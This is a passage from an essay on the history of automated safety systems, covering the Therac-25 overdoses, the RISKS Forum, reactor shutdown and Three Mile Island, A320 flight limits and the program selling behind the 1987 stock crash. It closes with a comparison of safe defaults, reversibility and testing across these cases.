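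A human was in the loop, since the operator had to press a key before the beam came on, but everything she knew about the dose came from the computer that had got it wrong. The first victim, in Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was not possible. In February 1986, AECL also told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, although it had already investigated one in Ontario.

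Leveson and Turner report that the older Therac-20 contained the same programming error that caused the Tyler accidents, but its interlocks stopped the beam and the error hurt nobody. As a result, nobody recognised it until after the accidents with the newer model.

Fixing the errors one at a time did not make the Therac-25 safe. Leveson and Turner concluded that "there will always be another bug", which is similar to Thompson's remark about moonrises. The eventual remedy included a circuit, separate from the software, that they describe as halting the beam after a single pulse if it detected an unsafe level of radiation. The circuit also made its decision automatically, because a person could not have reacted within one pulse. It could be trusted with that decision because it measured only one thing and could only turn the beam off. Thirty years later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that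 manufacturers of medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons still often replaced such hardware with software.

### Computer scientists compare notes

The hospitals had no easy way to learn about one another's accidents, but computer scientists were starting to collect accident reports in the same years. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI International edited a software newsletter for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists. He went through its back issues for a panel on human safety and circulated the failures he found in *Computer Disasters* (Neumann, 1983).

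According to Communications of the ACM, the ACM's governing council had been debating how far the society should speak about the real-world effects of computers. On 8 October 1984 it passed a resolution rejecting the idea that computers were infallible and pointing to the growing number of lives that depended on them in fields including transport, weapons and medicine. The council thought that developers could reduce the risks to a reasonable level but not to zero, and that the public had a right to proper precautions before anyone installed such systems.

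The resolution opened the first issue of the RISKS Forum, an electronic digest that Neumann began moderating for the ACM on 1 August 1985. The digest ran to 45 issues in its first six months. The index in *RISKS-1.46* (Neumann, 1986) lists messages on diagnostic programs that might need FDA approval, pharmacy computers, false arrests and a failure that shut a stock exchange. Parnas, Weizenbaum, Jacky and Clifford Johnson wrote in, and in January 1986 readers discussed over several issues "putting the man in the loop" of missile defence.

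John McCarthy objected to the premise in *The risks of not using computers* (1985), arguing that not using computers also carried real risks, but that "it takes imagination to think of them". One of his examples involved a wanted murderer and police computers that somebody had prevented from sharing data. He had identified a real bias, because a forum that collects failures will receive reports about a patient burned by a radiation machine, but not about a patient who died of meningitis because the ward had no program like MYCIN.

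### The reactor that shut itself down

Thompson was also sure that reliable automatic safety control for nuclear reactors was impossible: "Not now, not in five years, not ever." Yet reactors already shut down automatically if the pressure, temperature or reaction rate passed a fixed limit. The control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction.

He objected to programs that would have to work out what was happening from ambiguous readings. An automatic shutdown system does not need a diagnosis, because stopping the reaction is the right response to almost any serious fault. In a common design, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so the rods also fall if the power fails. Several instruments measure each quantity. If any two of four instruments can trigger a shutdown, one broken instrument can neither cause nor prevent a shutdown. Technicians can test the instruments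 one at a time while the plant runs. An unnecessary shutdown loses the company some electricity and causes the operators some trouble.

But after the chain reaction stops, radioactive material in the core keeps producing heat, at first about 6 percent of the reactor's full output. For a reactor that was generating 2,700 megawatts of heat, that is about 160 megawatts, and something has to carry it away.

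The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began on 28 March 1979 with a fault in the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

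Emergency pumps started automatically and injected 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators cut this to less than 100. They had learned to keep the water in one tank, the pressurizer, at a certain level, and the gauge showed it rising, so they feared that the whole system was filling up. In fact it was losing water. About 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes, or

32,000 ÷ 100 = 320 gallons a minute,

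which the emergency pumps could have replaced three times over. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the core would have escaped damage, despite the stuck valve, if the operators had not reduced the flow. The upper part of the core was uncovered for long periods and badly damaged, though little radioactive iodine escaped from the plant.

At Three Mile Island, the automatic system responded correctly, and the operators who overrode it turned a minor fault into the worst accident in the history of American nuclear power. Even so, the President's Commission on the accident did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the trivial ones. The alarm printer fell more than an hour and a half behind. Eighteen months earlier, operators at a similar plant, Davis-Besse,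 had made the same mistake with the emergency pumps. That reactor was running at 9 percent of full power, and nothing serious happened. Engineers who studied the incident wrote warnings, but nobody passed them on to the operators at other plants.

Thompson took the accident as a sign that engineers were a long way from combining people's general intelligence with a computer's narrow skill under pressure. The industry kept both people and computers. American regulators told operators to leave the emergency pumps running until readings showed the water was well below boiling. West German designers automated enough of the early response that operators would not have to act for the first 30 minutes. Both measures left people in charge but made it harder for them to act on a first impression.

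### A computer that could refuse the pilot

The Airbus A320, which entered airline service in 1988, went further than the nuclear plants, where operators could still turn the emergency pumps down. An A320 pilot moves a small stick that sends a request to the flight computers, and the computers move the control surfaces. In normal operation they will not bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, raise the nose beyond 30 degrees, or let it fly at so steep an angle to the air that it stalls. They also limit the load on the airframe to 2.5 times the force of gravity. The figures fit together, because an aircraft in a level turn carries a load of 1 divided by the cosine of its bank angle:

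1 ÷ cos 67° ≈ 2.6.

A steeper level turn would therefore exceed the load limit anyway.

Under this arrangement, the pilot chooses what the aircraft should do, and the computer can refuse. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels don't cover this case, because in them the computer proposes and the person objects. Airbus argued that the limits helped in an emergency. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and get the steepest climb the aircraft can safely manage, without having to judge how steep that is.

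Boeing preferred to give the pilot final authority. In its 777, introduced in 1995, the controls become harder to move as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it. Supporters of this design often cite China Airlines Flight 006. On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747 with 274 people aboard lost power in one engine over the Pacific, rolled over and fell 31,500 feet. The crew pulled out of the dive at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity), which tore pieces off the tail, but everybody survived. They might have died if a computer had limited the aircraft to 2.5 g.

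It might also have prevented the dive, because the aircraft would have had to roll well past 67 degrees to turn over. The crew got into trouble partly because they trusted an automatic system. The captain had left the autopilot to correct for the uneven thrust and did not notice how poorly it was doing so until he switched it off. The case doesn't show which design is safer.

The A320's first fatal accident happened on 26 June 1988, when one flew slowly along a runway at an air show in Habsheim, France, at a height of about 30 feet, and hit the trees beyond it. Three of the 136 people on board died. The captain had pulled back on the stick, but the computers did not raise the nose further because the aircraft was on the edge of a stall. He blamed the aircraft, but the official inquiry blamed him for flying too low and too slowly and for adding power too late. The A320 could add power automatically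 when it was about to stall, but not below 100 feet, because the function would have interfered with landing. This exception was sensible, but it meant that the function was also unavailable to a pilot flying at 30 feet who did not intend to land.

Airlines still bought the A320 in large numbers. Test pilots could fly it to each limit at a safe height and see whether the computers stopped it from going further. Its programmers did not have to plan for an enemy who changed tactics, because the laws of flight are fixed. Several computers running different programs checked one another, and if too many of them or their sensors failed, the system removed its limits in stages and left the pilot to fly the plane.

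### Programmed selling in October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6 percent, its largest one-day fall. President Reagan appointed a task force under Nicholas Brady, an investment banker. The task force reported in January 1988 that "portfolio insurance", a method of limiting losses by selling automatically as prices fell, had played a large part in the crash.

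Suppose a pension fund has $100 million and never wants to have less than $80 million. One simple rule is to keep three times the $20 million difference, or $60 million, in shares and the rest in cash. If share prices drop by 10 percent, the fund loses $6 million and has $94 million left. The rule now allows only 3 × $14 million = $42 million in shares. The fund still holds $54 million in shares, so it has to sell $12 million.

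This works well for one fund. If many large funds follow similar rules, their sales push prices down, and the lower prices trigger more sales. The Brady report estimated that funds had insured between $60 billion and $90 billion in this way. After several days of falling prices, their rules required at least $12 billion of sales by the end of Friday 16 October, but the funds had sold less than $4 billion. On Monday they tried to catch up by selling the equivalent of about $4 billion in index futures, contracts whose price follows the whole market. These sales made up about 40 percent of the public's futures sales that day. Other traders bought the cheap futures and used computers to sell the matching shares in New York, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market.

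People were in the loop for much of this selling. A program calculated how much to sell, and a fund manager or trader usually placed the order. But funds adopted portfolio insurance so that nobody would have to judge whether a fall was about to end, and a manager who made that judgment would have been abandoning the method. Managers who followed the program resembled the Strategic Air Command's duty controller, who alerted the bombers because his instructions required it.

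It is less certain that the programs caused the crash. The economist Richard Roll pointed out in 1988 that share prices fell by more than 20 percent that month in 19 of 23 countries, many of which had little computerised trading. The programs probably sped up the American fall without starting it.

The Brady report recommended "circuit breakers", and in October 1988 the exchanges adopted them. Trading would stop for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, which was then about 12 percent, and for two hours if it fell 400. The halts were automatic, so no official had to decide whether the selling was reasonable. They gave people time to look for buyers and to find out whether the firms they dealt with could still pay. But they also prevented anyone who urgently needed cash from selling, and investors who expected a halt might rush to sell before it came. Many funds dropped portfolio insurance,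 though nobody banned it, because it had failed to protect them in the kind of fall it was meant for.

### Stopping, undoing and testing

Many of these outcomes depended on whether the system had a safe fallback when the right action was unclear, whether people could undo its mistakes, and whether anyone could test it under realistic conditions.

| Task | Safe default | Mistakes reversible | Realistic tests |
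|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending antibiotics | Leave it to the physician | Often, by changing the drug | Yes, on past cases |
| Controlling a radiation beam | Turn the beam off | No | Of ordinary treatments, but not of every sequence of keystrokes |
| Shutting down a reactor | Shut down | Yes, by restarting it | Yes |
| Limiting an airliner's manoeuvres | Return control to the pilot | Usually, with enough height | Yes, in flight |
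| Selling shares as prices fall | Stop trading, at some cost | Rarely | Not with so many funds selling at once |

Automatic shutdown did well on all three counts, and people accepted it with little argument. Portfolio insurance did badly on two. Its designers could test their rules on past prices, but those prices came from markets where few others followed the same rules. These tests, like the simulated attacks that worried Parnas, left out something that the real event would contain.

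These three properties do not explain every case. MYCIN did well on all three but never prescribed without a physician's approval, because approval took so little time that removing it would have gained almost nothing. Hospitals accepted the Therac-25 even though nobody could undo an overdose. They were buying a radiation machine with a convenient computer attached, and probably few of them knew how many of its safeguards now existed only in software.

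Which default is safe also depends on the situation. Turning off a radiation beam is safe at any moment, but shutting down a reactor is safe only if the cooling continues. An aircraft cannot stop until it has landed, so the A320's designers had to fall back on a pilot, who might have flown only with the computers' protection for months.
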